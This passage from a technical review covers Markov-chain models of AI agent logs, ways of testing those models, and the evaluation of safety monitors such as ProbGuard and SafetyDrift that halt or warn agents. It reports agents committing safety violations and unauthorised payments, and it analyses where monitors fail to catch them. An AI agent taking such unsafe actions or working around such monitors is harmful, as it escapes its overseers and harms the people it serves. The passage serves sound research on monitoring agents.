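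Their program starts with an MDP of the task in PRISM's language. It prompts the language model for an action with a description of the current state in words, then adds the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state. The result is a Markov chain, because the language model has chosen an action in each state, and Storm can compute the exact probability of reaching the goal or running out of fuel. There is no sampling error because no probabilities are estimated from counts. The language models generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning for the same tasks.

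The method requires the language model to give the same answer each time it sees the same state, so Gross and colleagues fix its random seed. The computed probability therefore describes the model with that seed, and another seed could lead to different actions. They suggest that the model's output probabilities might allow exact checks without a fixed seed, but the software they used to run the models did not provide them. The method also needs an agent that decides from the current state alone and a complete description of the agent's environment. A refund agent, by contrast, rereads the conversation before each call, and no one has specified the probabilities of what its customers will say next.

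## What the chain adds to counting successes

If every logged run is complete, all runs start in the same state and the analyst does no smoothing, the chain's probability of eventual success always equals the share of logged runs that succeeded. This is true even if the agent violates the Markov property. The refund chain's probability of a refund is 69%, the same as the share of logged runs that ended in one (483 of 700), but this match is not evidence that the chain is a good model of the agent.

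### Why the two figures must agree

Let r be the number of runs, and let n be the list of visits to the working states, which is (700, 690, 260) for U, V and E. Every visit either starts a run or follows a move from a working state. For all states at once, this gives

n = r·a + nQ

Here a is (1, 0, 0), because every run starts in U, and Q is again the table of probabilities for moves among the working states. Rearranging gives n/r = a(I − Q)⁻¹. The left-hand side is the average number of visits to each state per logged run, and the right-hand side is the chain's expected number of visits to each state.

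The chain's probability of success is the sum, over all states, of the expected visits to each state times the probability of moving from it to success. For state i, this product is nᵢ/r × (successes from i)/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of logged visits to i and r is the number of runs. The nᵢ cancels, so the sum is the total number of successes divided by r. In the refund chain, only V leads to *Done*, so the probability of success is 690/700 × 483/690 = 483/700.

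This follows from counting alone, without the Markov property, so even a chain with useless states passes the test. For example, if the analyst merges U, V and E into a single working state, the logs contain 1,650 steps from that state, of which 483 lead to a refund and 217 to failure. The probability of eventual success is 483/(483 + 217), which is again 0.69.

Grünewälder and Obermayer (2009) state a more general version for reinforcement learning in *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator*, where the goal is to estimate the total reward after a given state. The value computed from the fitted chain equals the plain average over runs if late rewards count as much as early ones and every relevant run passes through that state. They credit the result to a 1996 paper by Singh and Sutton.

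The same identity holds for other endings and for the average run length, which is 1,650/700, or 2.36 steps. When 7 of the failed runs were unauthorised payments, the chain's 1% risk of such a payment was 7/700. If the logs contain no unauthorised payment, any risk above zero in the chain comes entirely from smoothing. A shop that only wants to know how likely its agent is, at the start of a run, to break a rule can count violations instead of using the chain.

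### Success within a step budget

The single-state chain gives the right probability of eventual success, but it assigns a 29% chance to a refund at the first step, although no logged run got one that early. It puts the chance of a refund within two steps at 46%, compared with 56% for the chain with three working states. The estimated chance of a refund within a given number of steps therefore depends on the choice of states.

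However, an analyst with complete logs can also count the share of runs that reached a refund by step two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the empirical curve of this share at each step limit as the baseline for the limits that the logs cover, and considers a fitted chain useful only if it follows that curve.

A chain can reproduce the curve exactly if the analyst estimates separate transition probabilities for each step, because the bookkeeping above then works throughout. Medical statisticians do this with the Aalen–Johansen estimator for patients who move between states of health. According to *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, the estimator consistently estimates the chance of being in each state at each time even without the Markov property, if patients leave the study at random. *Nonparametric analysis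 of nonhomogeneous multistate processes with clustered observations* credits Datta and Satten with the proof for independent patients and extends it to patients in related groups. In a shop's logs, runs from the same day might form such a group.

The ordinary chain, which uses the same probabilities at every step, is more useful for budgets longer than any logged run. Suppose the shop has always stopped its slow refund agent after five steps, by which point 31% of runs have succeeded. The chain predicts that 49% would succeed with a limit of ten steps, which can't be estimated by counting successes in these logs. The prediction assumes that the same probabilities still apply in steps six to ten, so it is too high if the agent tries the easy solutions first.

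### The outlook in the middle of a run

A monitor needs the chance of success from the current state, such as E. The direct estimate is the fraction of runs through E that ended in a refund. Of the 700 runs, 182 (26%) reached E, so the estimate of 0.50 has a 95% margin of error of about 7.3 percentage points.

The chain uses more of the data than counting successes does. When a run moves from E to V, the chain estimates the rest of the run from all 690 visits to V, most of them by runs that never had an error. If the visits are independent, this reduces the margin to about 6.3 points.

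The gain can be far larger. Suppose the identity service is down for 20 further runs, so staff verify these customers by phone and each run moves straight to V. If 80% of these runs succeeded, the direct method would give a margin of about 18 points. The chain gives these runs the same chance of success as any other run in V, with a margin of about 3 points.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023) analyse this effect in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. Temporal difference learning estimates the value of a state from the estimated values of the states that follow it, which for a finite list of states amounts to solving the fitted chain. In their example, a company randomly shows visitors one of 100 web pages. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy anything, so estimating each page's sales rate from its own sales would take a very large number of visitors.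 The chain instead multiplies each page's click rate by a single checkout success rate, estimated from the visitors to all 100 pages.

The chain's gain over direct averaging depends on how often runs with different beginnings reach the same intermediate states, and can range from zero to very large. In a simulation with five states at each of up to 120 steps, the chain's mean squared error for the value of a starting state was about a fifth of that of direct averaging. For the difference in value between two starting states, the chain's error was up to 100 times smaller than that of direct averaging, because its estimates for the two states share most of their errors from later steps, and these cancel in the subtraction.

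This assumes that all runs in the same state have the same chance of success, however they got there. If the payment service rejects cards more often for customers verified by phone, the 80% estimate is too high for them, and additional ordinary runs will not correct it. Cheikhi and Russo point out that their shortcut is biased if the chance of a sale at the checkout depends strongly on which page the visitor saw.

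The medical literature makes the same distinction. According to the transplant paper, without the Markov property the Aalen–Johansen estimator does not give consistent probabilities for patients who are already in a given state at a given time. One alternative is a "landmark" version, which uses only those patients. This is close to counting the runs that passed through E, and it loses data in the same way.

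An analyst could satisfy the Markov property by defining each state as the run's entire history so far. But then runs that diverge never share a state again, and the chain's estimate for each state is just the share of successes among the runs with exactly that history. The chain can improve on counting only by treating some different histories as the same state, which introduces error when those histories have different chances of success.

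Even when the Markov property holds, the chain can have a larger error than direct averaging, as examples from Grünewälder and Obermayer show. They also prove that if no state can occur twice in a run, the chain's estimate has the smallest error of any unbiased estimate. But the refund chain has loops, such as a repeated identity check, and loops usually make the chain's estimates biased, though the bias vanishes exponentially as the number of runs grows.

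### What if one step changes?

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* motivates its method with the example of a financial technology team whose refund agent passes 72% of benchmark tasks. Before running the benchmark again, the team wants to know how adding a fallback tool would affect the pass rate.

Suppose the shop in our example adds a fallback tool for identity checks. The tool raises the probability of moving from E to V from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers the probability of failing from E from 0.3 to 0.1. Of the three equations for the chances of a refund from U, V and E, only the last one changes:

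e = 0.7v + 0.2e

This gives e = 0.875v. With the other two equations unchanged, v = 0.7/0.825 = 0.848, e = 0.742 and u = 0.753. The success rate rises from 69% to about 75.3% if nothing else changes.

We can check this result against the counts. In the old logs, 78 runs failed from E. Cutting the probability of failure from 0.3 to 0.1 would prevent 52 of these failures, and those runs would continue from V, from which 84.8% of runs now end in a refund. That would add 44 refunds, raising the total from 483 to 527, and 527/700 is 0.753.

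The chain can also be used to compare changes. If the shop instead bought a payment service that fails half as often, so that V led to E with probability 0.1 and to *Done* with probability 0.8, the success rate would be 73.6%. Both changes together would give 77.8%, a gain of 8.8 points. This is less than the sum of their separate gains, 10.9 points, because a better payment service leaves fewer errors for the fallback tool to repair.

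For small changes, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* estimates the effect from the old chain alone by multiplying the expected visits to the changed state, the change in probability and the old chance of success from the new destination. For the fallback tool, this gives 0.371 × 0.2 × 0.80, or 5.9 points instead of 6.3. The estimate ignores the possibility that the fallback tool saves the same run more than once. The paper also derives an upper bound on the size of the effect and recommends using it to decide which changes deserve a new benchmark run. Here the bound is about 1.47, which is too loose to help because no probability can change by more than 1.

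The what-if calculation depends on the Markov property even more than the mid-run estimate does, because it concerns runs that never happened. The 52 saved runs would all have failed with the old tool, so their customers may be harder to serve than the typical customer in V. If only half of these runs ended in a refund, the success rate would be 72.7%.

The new tool may also change the agent's behaviour elsewhere. A language model usually receives the list of available tools at every step, so a longer list could affect its choices even in runs without errors. If the probability of passing the identity check at the first step fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and the probability of failure rose by the same amount, the overall success rate would be 71.1%, eliminating two thirds of the gain. The calculation is useful for deciding what to test next, but the shop has to run the agent with the tool to find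 out its actual effect.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Benchmarks often run an agent several times on each task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which matters to a developer who can test several attempts and keep the best. *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, which matters to a shop that has to serve every customer correctly.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives both from one chain. If R is the probability of eventual success and the runs are independent with the same R, then

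pass^k = Rᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ

For the refund agent with k = 3, pass^3 is 0.69³, or 33%, and pass@3 is 1 − 0.31³, or 97%. The paper adds a third measure, the curve of success by step limit. A team can compute all three from the chain without a new benchmark run, as long as the assumptions hold. It can also convert pass@k directly to pass^k, but neither determines the curve, which depends on the chain's individual transitions.

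The formulas for pass@k and pass^k use only R, which for complete logs is the pass rate. The chain becomes useful when repeated runs also have a step limit. Suppose the shop allows four steps per customer. A single run of up to four steps succeeds 65.8% of the time. Starting again after two steps without success looks much better, because a run of up to two steps succeeds 56% of the time, and two independent runs of that length produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.44², or 81%.

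But two runs for the same customer are not independent. The first identity check rejects the customer in 10% of runs, and it would probably reject the same customer again in a second run. If it always does, the 81% falls to 77%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that such shared conditions can only raise pass^k and lower pass@k. Suppose each task has its own success probability p and runs of the same task are independent. Then pass^k is the average of pᵏ over the tasks, which is at least Rᵏ, and pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ. For k = 2, each measure differs from its bound by exactly the variance of p across tasks. The table shows three cases with the same overall pass rate of 69%.

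| Tasks | All three runs succeed | At least one run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All have a 69% success rate | 33% | 97% |
| Half have a 98% success rate, half have 40% | 50% | 89% |
| Every run of the same task ends the same way | 69% | 69% |

An agent therefore succeeds three times in a row more often than the simple formula predicts, because most of these streaks come from the easy tasks. A second or third attempt also helps less than predicted, because most failures occur on the hard tasks. An agent might come close to the extreme case in the last row if its language model always picks the most likely output and its tools return the same results every time.

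The paper suggests using the gap between the measured pass^k and Rᵏ as a warning that runs share hidden conditions. Measuring this gap requires several runs of each task, which ordinary customer logs don't contain. Nearly any benchmark will show some gap, since its tasks are rarely equally hard. A large gap is a reason to fit separate chains for easy and hard tasks.

### Chains built by querying the model

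An analyst with access to the language model can obtain some transition probabilities without logs. One method, described in the previous section, is to query the model for its action in every reachable state of a small task. The resulting probabilities are exact, but only if the random seed is fixed and the model's action depends on the current state alone.

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models in this way. On Frozen Lake, four of them had a 96% to 98% chance of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of zero, but it never reached the goal either. Its chain contained only four states, and any route from the start to the goal crosses at least seven squares. A safety query therefore needs to be paired with one about success.

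Querying the language model takes most of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 1.5B needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, and it had not finished a simplified stock-trading task after five hours. Llama 3.2 3B completed the same task, with 691 states, in about 11 minutes.

A language model also computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a chain from these probabilities with a program called LLMChecker. Each state is the entire text so far, so the Markov property holds by construction and the random seed no longer matters. LLMChecker has three settings that keep the chain finite.

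- **α** is the share of the probability to keep at each step. The program adds the likeliest tokens until their total reaches α.
- **k** is the maximum number of tokens to keep at each step, even if their total is still below α.
- **L** is the number of tokens to generate, between 2 and 10 in the experiments.

All remaining probability goes to a terminal state. A separate program scores each text, for example on sentiment or gendered words, so that Storm can compute the chance of reaching a given score.

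One test calculated how likely Mistral 7B's next five tokens after "The player won because" were to lean towards men. With α = 0.8 and k = 15, the chain had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The resulting probability of 3.65% is exact for the shortened process but only a lower bound for the model itself.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) build the same kind of chain and assign the discarded probability to an "unknown" state. They show that at least αᴸ of the total probability remains after L tokens if the cap k never takes effect. With α = 0.8 and five tokens, that guarantees only 33%. The discarded texts could hold up to the other 67%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%, though it is probably much nearer the lower end. In a two-token test with Gemma 2B and α = 0.9, Gross and colleagues raised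 the cap from 9 tokens to 32,000. The number of states rose from 499 to 9,637, but the answer rose only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

This approach does not extend easily to agents. If a single tool call takes 50 tokens, keeping 90% of the probability at each token guarantees only 0.5% of the total probability by the end of the call. Keeping two tokens at each step would still produce about 10¹⁵ different texts. The language model's probabilities also cover only what it writes, so the shop would still need its logs to estimate how often the identity service times out and what customers reply.

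## Testing whether the chain describes the agent

When a tool call fails, the refund agent's run enters state E. From there, the chain's probability of ending in a refund is 50%, whether the failure is the run's first or its fifth. To check this against the logs, the analyst splits the 260 visits to E into the first error of each run and all later errors, then counts again for each group.

| Visit to E | Visits | To V | To E | To *Failed* | Chance of a refund |
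|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error of the run | 200 | 120 | 40 | 40 | 0.46 |
| Later error | 60 | 10 | 12 | 38 | 0.15 |
| Pooled, as in the chain | 260 | 130 | 52 | 78 | 0.50 |

An error also changes what happens in V. Of the 560 visits to V before any error, 391 lead to *Done*, 130 to E and 39 to *Failed*. Of the 130 visits after an error, 92 lead to *Done*, 8 to E and 30 to *Failed*. The chance of failing from V rises from 7% to 23%.

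The 0.46 comes straight from the counts, because 92 of the 200 runs with an error ended in a refund. (The pooled chain implies that only 182 runs have an error, which is the number that earlier sections used.) For the 0.15, let w be the chance of a refund from V after an error, and l the chance after a later error:

w = 92/130 + (8/130)l

l = (10/60)w + (12/60)l

The solution is w = 0.72 and l = 0.15. Both groups do worse than the chain's 0.50. One reason is that the chain gives every run that returns to V the 80% success rate of all runs in V, but only 72% of runs succeed from V after an error.

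The overall chance of a refund is still 0.69 with the split, as it must be for complete logs, so you can't detect the problem from the pass rate. But with a safety threshold of 0.3, a monitor that uses the pooled chain never intervenes in E, even after repeated errors, when only 15% of runs can still be expected to succeed. Collecting more traces would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't correct this mistake.

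### Adding one step of memory

In this example we knew where to split. A more general test compares the chain with a *second-order* chain, whose probabilities depend on the current state and the one before it. For the refund agent, this splits the visits to V as above, into 560 from U and 130 from E.

The second-order chain always fits the logs at least as well, because it has more probabilities to adjust. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) corrects for this:

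AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

Here k is the number of probabilities the analyst has to estimate, and ℓ is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed transitions. A lower AIC is better. V has three successors, so its row needs two probabilities, since the third follows from them. Dividing the row adds two more, which raises the AIC by 4, but it also increases ℓ by 20.9, which lowers the AIC by 41.9. The AIC falls by about 38 overall, so the extra memory is clearly justified for V.

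For E, the second-order chain would distinguish only 52 of the 60 later errors from first errors. The other 8 came from V, and one step of memory isn't enough to identify them.

The test's result depends on the amount of data. With 30 runs in the same proportions, dividing the row for V would gain only 1.8 points against a penalty of 4, so the test would accept the pooled chain even though the agent is the same. With a very large log, the test will reject almost any chain, because even a tiny amount of memory becomes detectable. The analyst should therefore also report how much the extra memory changes the answers, such as the fall from 0.50 to 0.15.

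Giving the chain a longer memory quickly increases the number of probabilities to estimate. A first-order chain with five working states, plus success and failure, has 30, and the second-order version has 150.

A related check, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, compares the chain's two-step predictions with the logs. The pooled chain gives a run in E a 41% chance of reaching *Failed* within two steps. In the logs the figure is about 54%, assuming that errors directly following another error end in failure as often as later errors in general. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applied this test to sequences of hidden "regimes" that it inferred from the behaviour of reasoning models. The sequences matched their two-step predictions better than shuffled sequences did, but this is an easy test to pass because shuffling destroys all order in time. In most runs, however,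 the first-order chain also scored better than a second-order one on a criterion similar to AIC.

### Comparing success times

TraceToChain, the program from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, combines the Akaike test with a test of *when* runs succeed.

1. From the chain, compute the share of all successes that should have arrived by each step.
2. Count the same shares among the successful runs in the logs.
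3. Find the largest gap between the two curves.
4. Reject the chain if a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

This is a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. Its p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large when the chain is correct. TraceToChain rejects the chain if the p-value is 0.05 or less, and accepts only chains that pass both tests.

The refund chain passes the time test. Suppose the logged runs succeed at the times that the split chain predicts.

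| Step limit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of refunds by then, pooled chain | 81% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| Share of refunds by then, logs | 81% | 87% | 99% | 100% |

The largest gap is 3.5 percentage points, at step four. With 483 refunds, the test rejects only if the gap exceeds about 6 points. The pooled chain is least accurate for runs with repeated failures, but most of these runs never succeed, so they contribute no success times.

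Applying the same test to failure times would help. The pooled chain puts 68% of failures in the first two steps, compared with 57% in the logs. With 217 failures, this 11-point gap exceeds the limit of about 9. TraceToChain doesn't include this test, although it would need no additional data.

The success-time test can detect other problems, such as an agent that becomes less likely to finish the longer it runs. But the standard version of the test assumes a continuous quantity, and step counts are whole numbers, so it is less likely to reject a chain that describes the agent poorly.

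### Predicting runs that the chain has not seen

A third approach is to fit the chain to half of the runs and predict the other half. The analyst should divide the logs by whole runs, because steps from the same run resemble each other. Comparing only the overall success rate would be a weak test, because the chain reproduces the rate of the half it was fitted to.

Next-state predictions are more informative. The usual score is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the chain gave to the move that happened. A move with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 scores 2. If the fresh runs have the same proportions as the old ones, the pooled chain scores 1.73 bits per later error and the split chain 1.31. The difference would be much smaller averaged over all 1,650 steps, so it helps to compute the score separately for the situations that matter.

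The most direct way to check a monitor is to collect the moments when it predicted about a 50% chance of success and count how many of those runs succeeded. Subgroups need the same check, because a chain can be right on average over all visits to a state and still wrong for every group of runs the shop cares about.

### TraceToChain's trials

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tried out its two tests on artificial traces, where the correct verdict was known.

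- **True chains.** It generated 30 sets of 300 traces from a first-order chain with five states. The combined test accepted all 30. With 30 trials, a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% is still possible.
- **Processes with longer memory.** It generated 15 sets from a second-order process. The success-time test rejected none of them, while the Akaike test rejected all 15, with AIC differences between 1,310 and 1,540 points.
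- **Fitted chains.** It generated 500 traces from each of seven chains that represented agent frameworks, and the combined test accepted all seven. The paper calls this a check of internal consistency, since the traces came from the chains under test.

The 15 sets with longer memory are the most useful result because they show that a chain can predict success times well and still be wrong about how the agent reaches success. The dependence in these sets was strong, though, and the trials don't show how weak it could be before the Akaike test failed to detect it.

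Another trial tested the whole procedure, including the clustering of steps into states. For each of the seven frameworks, the program fitted a chain to 200 traces and predicted what share of another 200 would succeed within each step limit up to 50. The largest gap between prediction and result was 5.3 percentage points, and the median over the frameworks was 4.8. With 200 runs, a share near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so even the true chain could have missed by this much.

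All of these traces were synthetic, and those in the last trial came from true Markov chains. The trial therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when there is one, but, as the paper points out, it can't show that real agents behave like chains. The paper leaves raw logs from SWE-bench (software bugs) and τ-bench (customer service) to future work. The labelled logs that Cho and colleagues used come from similar tasks, so anyone could run both of TraceToChain's tests on them.

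### SafetyDrift's check

*SafetyDrift* tested its chain of five risk levels on traces from Claude Sonnet working in simulated environments. It compared how often chains with different amounts of memory correctly predicted the next risk level.

| Memory | Correct predictions | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Current level | 75.3% | −0.631 |
| Current and previous level | 81.6% | −0.546 |
| Current and two previous levels | 83.6% | −0.494 |

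A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if earlier levels made no difference, rejected the first-order chain (p < 0.001). TraceToChain's rule would almost certainly reject it too. If the log-likelihoods are averages over the 2,375 training transitions, the second-order chain raises ℓ by about 200. It needs at most 80 extra probabilities, so its AIC is at least 240 points lower.

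SafetyDrift kept the first-order chain anyway. It also built a second-order monitor, which detected exactly the same share of violations in the 72 test traces, with the same share of false alarms. This is a reasonable argument for using the first-order chain in that monitor, but not for trusting the chain's probabilities in general. A monitor only checks whether a probability crosses its threshold, and two chains can give very different probabilities that fall on the same side of it. In the refund example, a threshold of 0.6 would trigger an intervention after every error with either chain, while a threshold of 0.3 would not.

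### History in other agents' logs

Cho and colleagues measured how well the current state of their automata predicts the next activity. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the cross-entropy was 2.85 bits without any context, 1.071 bits given the current state, and about 0.69 bits with methods that used a longer history. The current state thus provides most of the available information about the next activity, but using earlier steps removes about a third of the remaining uncertainty.

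Nearly all of this gain may come from taking one more previous activity into account. In a separate estimate for the same agent, the uncertainty was 1.06 bits given one previous activity, 0.80 given two and 0.79 given three. This is probably due to how the logs label activities. About half of all visits are to a state called "user:text", which seems to contain the output of the agent's commands but does not record which command the agent has just run. Including the command in the label would probably remove much of the apparent memory.

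For another coding dataset, SWE-smith, the second activity reduced the uncertainty only from 0.63 to 0.55 bits. For the web-browsing dataset Mind2Web, the estimate rose from 0.74 to 0.79 bits before falling to 0.68. More context can't increase the true uncertainty, so differences of this size in a set of 500 traces are partly noise.

Better prediction of the next step did not lead to better prediction of failure. When Cho and colleagues computed their measures of unusual behaviour from two activities of context instead of one, the average AUROC fell by 0.021. History still helps predict the outcome, however. In another of their experiments, features from the last two transitions of a SWE-agent run predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.693, and features from the last ten with 0.825. For SWE-smith the rise was smaller, from 0.540 to 0.590. If the current state contained everything relevant,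 the earlier transitions would not have improved the predictions.

Errors seem to be the part of an agent's history that matters most. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software tasks, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A chain that ignored this difference would give each software step an error risk of roughly 5%, which is too high after a correct step and about an eighth of the observed rate after a wrong one.

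*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for SWE-agent with GPT-4. The agent's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after one failed edit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs by hand for signs that an agent's own mistakes had led it to make more. It found such signs in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). It warns that judging single steps in these tasks is subjective.

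The effect can last longer than one step. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested whether a language model that shows a behaviour in a conversation keeps showing it. The most recent turn had by far the largest influence, but turns two and three steps back still mattered. The test used conversations, so the result may not carry over to tool calls.

None of this proves that errors *cause* further errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that task difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of failure at each call, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Even if the calls within a task are independent, a call fails 21% of the time after a success and 46% of the time after a failure, because a task is more likely to be hard if one of its calls has failed.

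The cause makes no difference for a monitor, since the risk is higher either way, but it matters for what-if calculations. If errors confuse the agent, a tool that prevents the first error will also prevent some later ones. If errors only indicate hard tasks, the tool will help less than the chain predicts.

### What to do when the chain fails

The simplest remedy is to add a predicate about the past, such as "this run has already had an error". This predicate increases the refund chain from five states to seven, because it splits V and E into two states each. The chain then gives the correct 0.46 and 0.15, and PRISM can still check it. However, there are fewer observations per state. The agent recovers from 10 of 60 later errors, or 17%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. With 30 runs there would be only two or three such errors.

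An analyst who doesn't know which part of the past matters can use pairs of states instead. SafetyDrift built its second-order monitor this way, as an ordinary chain with 25 states. The 25-state automaton for SWE-agent would have up to 625 pairs, though many would never occur.

The log also has to contain the relevant part of the past. A failed tool call leaves an error message, but many wrong steps do not. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their own mistake in only about one run in seven. A predicate for "an earlier step was wrong" would therefore need a judge, which would introduce labelling errors. The analyst should repeat the tests on new traces after adding any predicate, because someone who tries twenty predicates will probably find one that seems to help by chance.

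If the runs come from different kinds of task, a separate chain for each kind may work better. SafetyDrift's pooled chain gave agents at the "mild" risk level a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% at "critical", even though "critical" is the more severe level. The "mild" level occurred mostly in research and communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while "critical" occurred in every category. With separate chains, the chance from "mild" was 85% in research and communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging. The risk levels were also in the expected order within each category.

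Dividing the traces by task type also leaves less data for each chain. SafetyDrift estimates that a reliable chain of five risk levels takes roughly 200 traces, but its four categories have only 67 to 100 each. The low risk estimates for system administration and debugging are based on only six violations. The monitor must also identify the task type correctly, or it will use the wrong chain.

When the logs don't record the difference between runs, the analyst can use a *hidden Markov model*, which infers an unobserved state from what the agent does. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the model starts with a 50% chance that a task is hard and raises it to 91% after one failed call. Such models are harder to use in a query. Cho and colleagues fitted some with as many states as their automata. These models replayed the traces about as well as the automata did, but their states had no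 labels, so nobody could tell what behaviour each one stood for.

If the problem is how long the agent stays in a state, a *semi-Markov model* may be enough. It replaces the constant chance of leaving with a distribution of waiting times, which the analyst must also estimate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests both kinds of model for chains that fail its tests, but TraceToChain does not yet include either.

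The last option is to withhold the chain's results, which the paper recommends whenever a test fails and no better model is available. The shop can still report anything it can count directly, such as the 69% pass rate, the share of refunds within four steps or the 46% of runs that recovered from an error. It would have to stop making predictions about longer step limits and untested tools until a chain passes.

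## What the monitors built on such chains achieved

A chain that fails the previous section's tests may still be good enough for timing a monitor's interventions. ProbGuard and SafetyDrift both evaluated their monitors on this, and Cho and colleagues compared ProbGuard's method with their own predictor on the same logs.

### ProbGuard on household tasks

In the ASE 2026 conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0, where a language model nearly always produces its most likely output. For each task, they learned a separate chain from 30 runs, far fewer than their sample-size bound requires.

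When the predicted chance of staying safe is low, ProbGuard can either halt the run or re-prompt the agent with a warning, which the agent can ignore. The warning names the safety rule, the current abstract state and the transition that makes a violation likely.

| Response and safety threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe outcomes left | Completions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | 100% | 100% |
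| Halt, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 71.8% | 82.5% |
| Halt, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 52.5% | 69.3% |
| Halt, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 12.8% | 34.2% |
| Halt, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| Re-prompt, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 34.6% | 80.4% |

The last two columns are arithmetic from the published rates. They divide each rate by the rate without a monitor.

Without a monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, so every run counted as one or the other. With halting at 0.9, they add up to only 13%, so ProbGuard stopped about 87% of all runs. Halting 87% of runs at random would also prevent most violations, so the fall in the unsafe rate from 40.63% to 2.60% is by itself weak evidence that ProbGuard can identify unsafe runs.

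Random halting would reduce unsafe outcomes and completions by the same proportion, leaving 13% of each. ProbGuard left 6.4% of the unsafe outcomes and 17.5% of the completions, so it did better than chance. The advantage is clearest at 0.7, where ProbGuard removed 87% of the unsafe outcomes and 66% of the completions.

A monitor that decides at random before every step whether to halt is harder to beat, because it halts long runs more often than short ones. If unsafe runs were 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as completed ones, it could produce all four halting results. Wang and colleagues do not report run lengths by outcome.

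The chains may also have learned which tasks are dangerous rather than how to recognise a dangerous run. If an agent at temperature 0 put a fork in the microwave in 29 of 30 runs, it will probably do so again. A monitor that halted every run of that task at the first step would beat the coin flip without observing anything the agent did.

Smoothing may explain why the strictest setting halts so many good runs. Suppose all 30 logged runs of a task were safe and passed through the same four states. Each state has three allowed successors, one of them unsafe. Add-one smoothing gives the agent a 1/33 chance of a violation at each step. The predicted chance of staying safe is then (32/33)⁴, or about 0.88, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would halt every run of the task, even though all the logged runs were safe.

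Re-prompting gave the best balance, with about as many completions as halting at 0.3 and half as many unsafe outcomes. However, the warning includes the safety rule, and a reminder of the rule might have helped even without a chain to time it. Wang and colleagues did not test a fixed reminder at every step.

The ProbGuard paper also compares its monitor with AgentSpec, an earlier monitor from the same group that checks hand-written rules after each action. ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens on average, partly because it stops some runs early. The paper gives no unsafe or completion rates for AgentSpec, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor is safer.

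### Warning times in a driving simulator

ProbGuard's second test used the driving system Apollo, which contains no language model, so its results concern the monitoring method more than language-model agents. For each violation, Wang and colleagues measured how many seconds earlier the predicted chance of staying safe had first fallen below the threshold. They compared the results with those of REDriver, an older monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule.

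| Violation | ProbGuard, 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.5 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Red light, scenario 2 | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 3.30 s |
| Collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s | 0.77 s |
| Red light, scenario 4 | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s | 3.53 s |
| Red light, scenario 5 | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s | 8.04 s |
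| Collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s | 1.71 s |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False alarms on safe drives** | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A long warning alone doesn't show that a monitor can predict danger, because raising an alarm at the start of every drive would give even longer warnings.

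At a threshold of 0.3, the only one without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One came only 0.01 seconds before, which is useless in practice because a single check takes about a tenth of a second. At this threshold, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver at its strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. Without REDriver's false-alarm rate, we can't tell which is better.

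### The claim of calibrated probabilities

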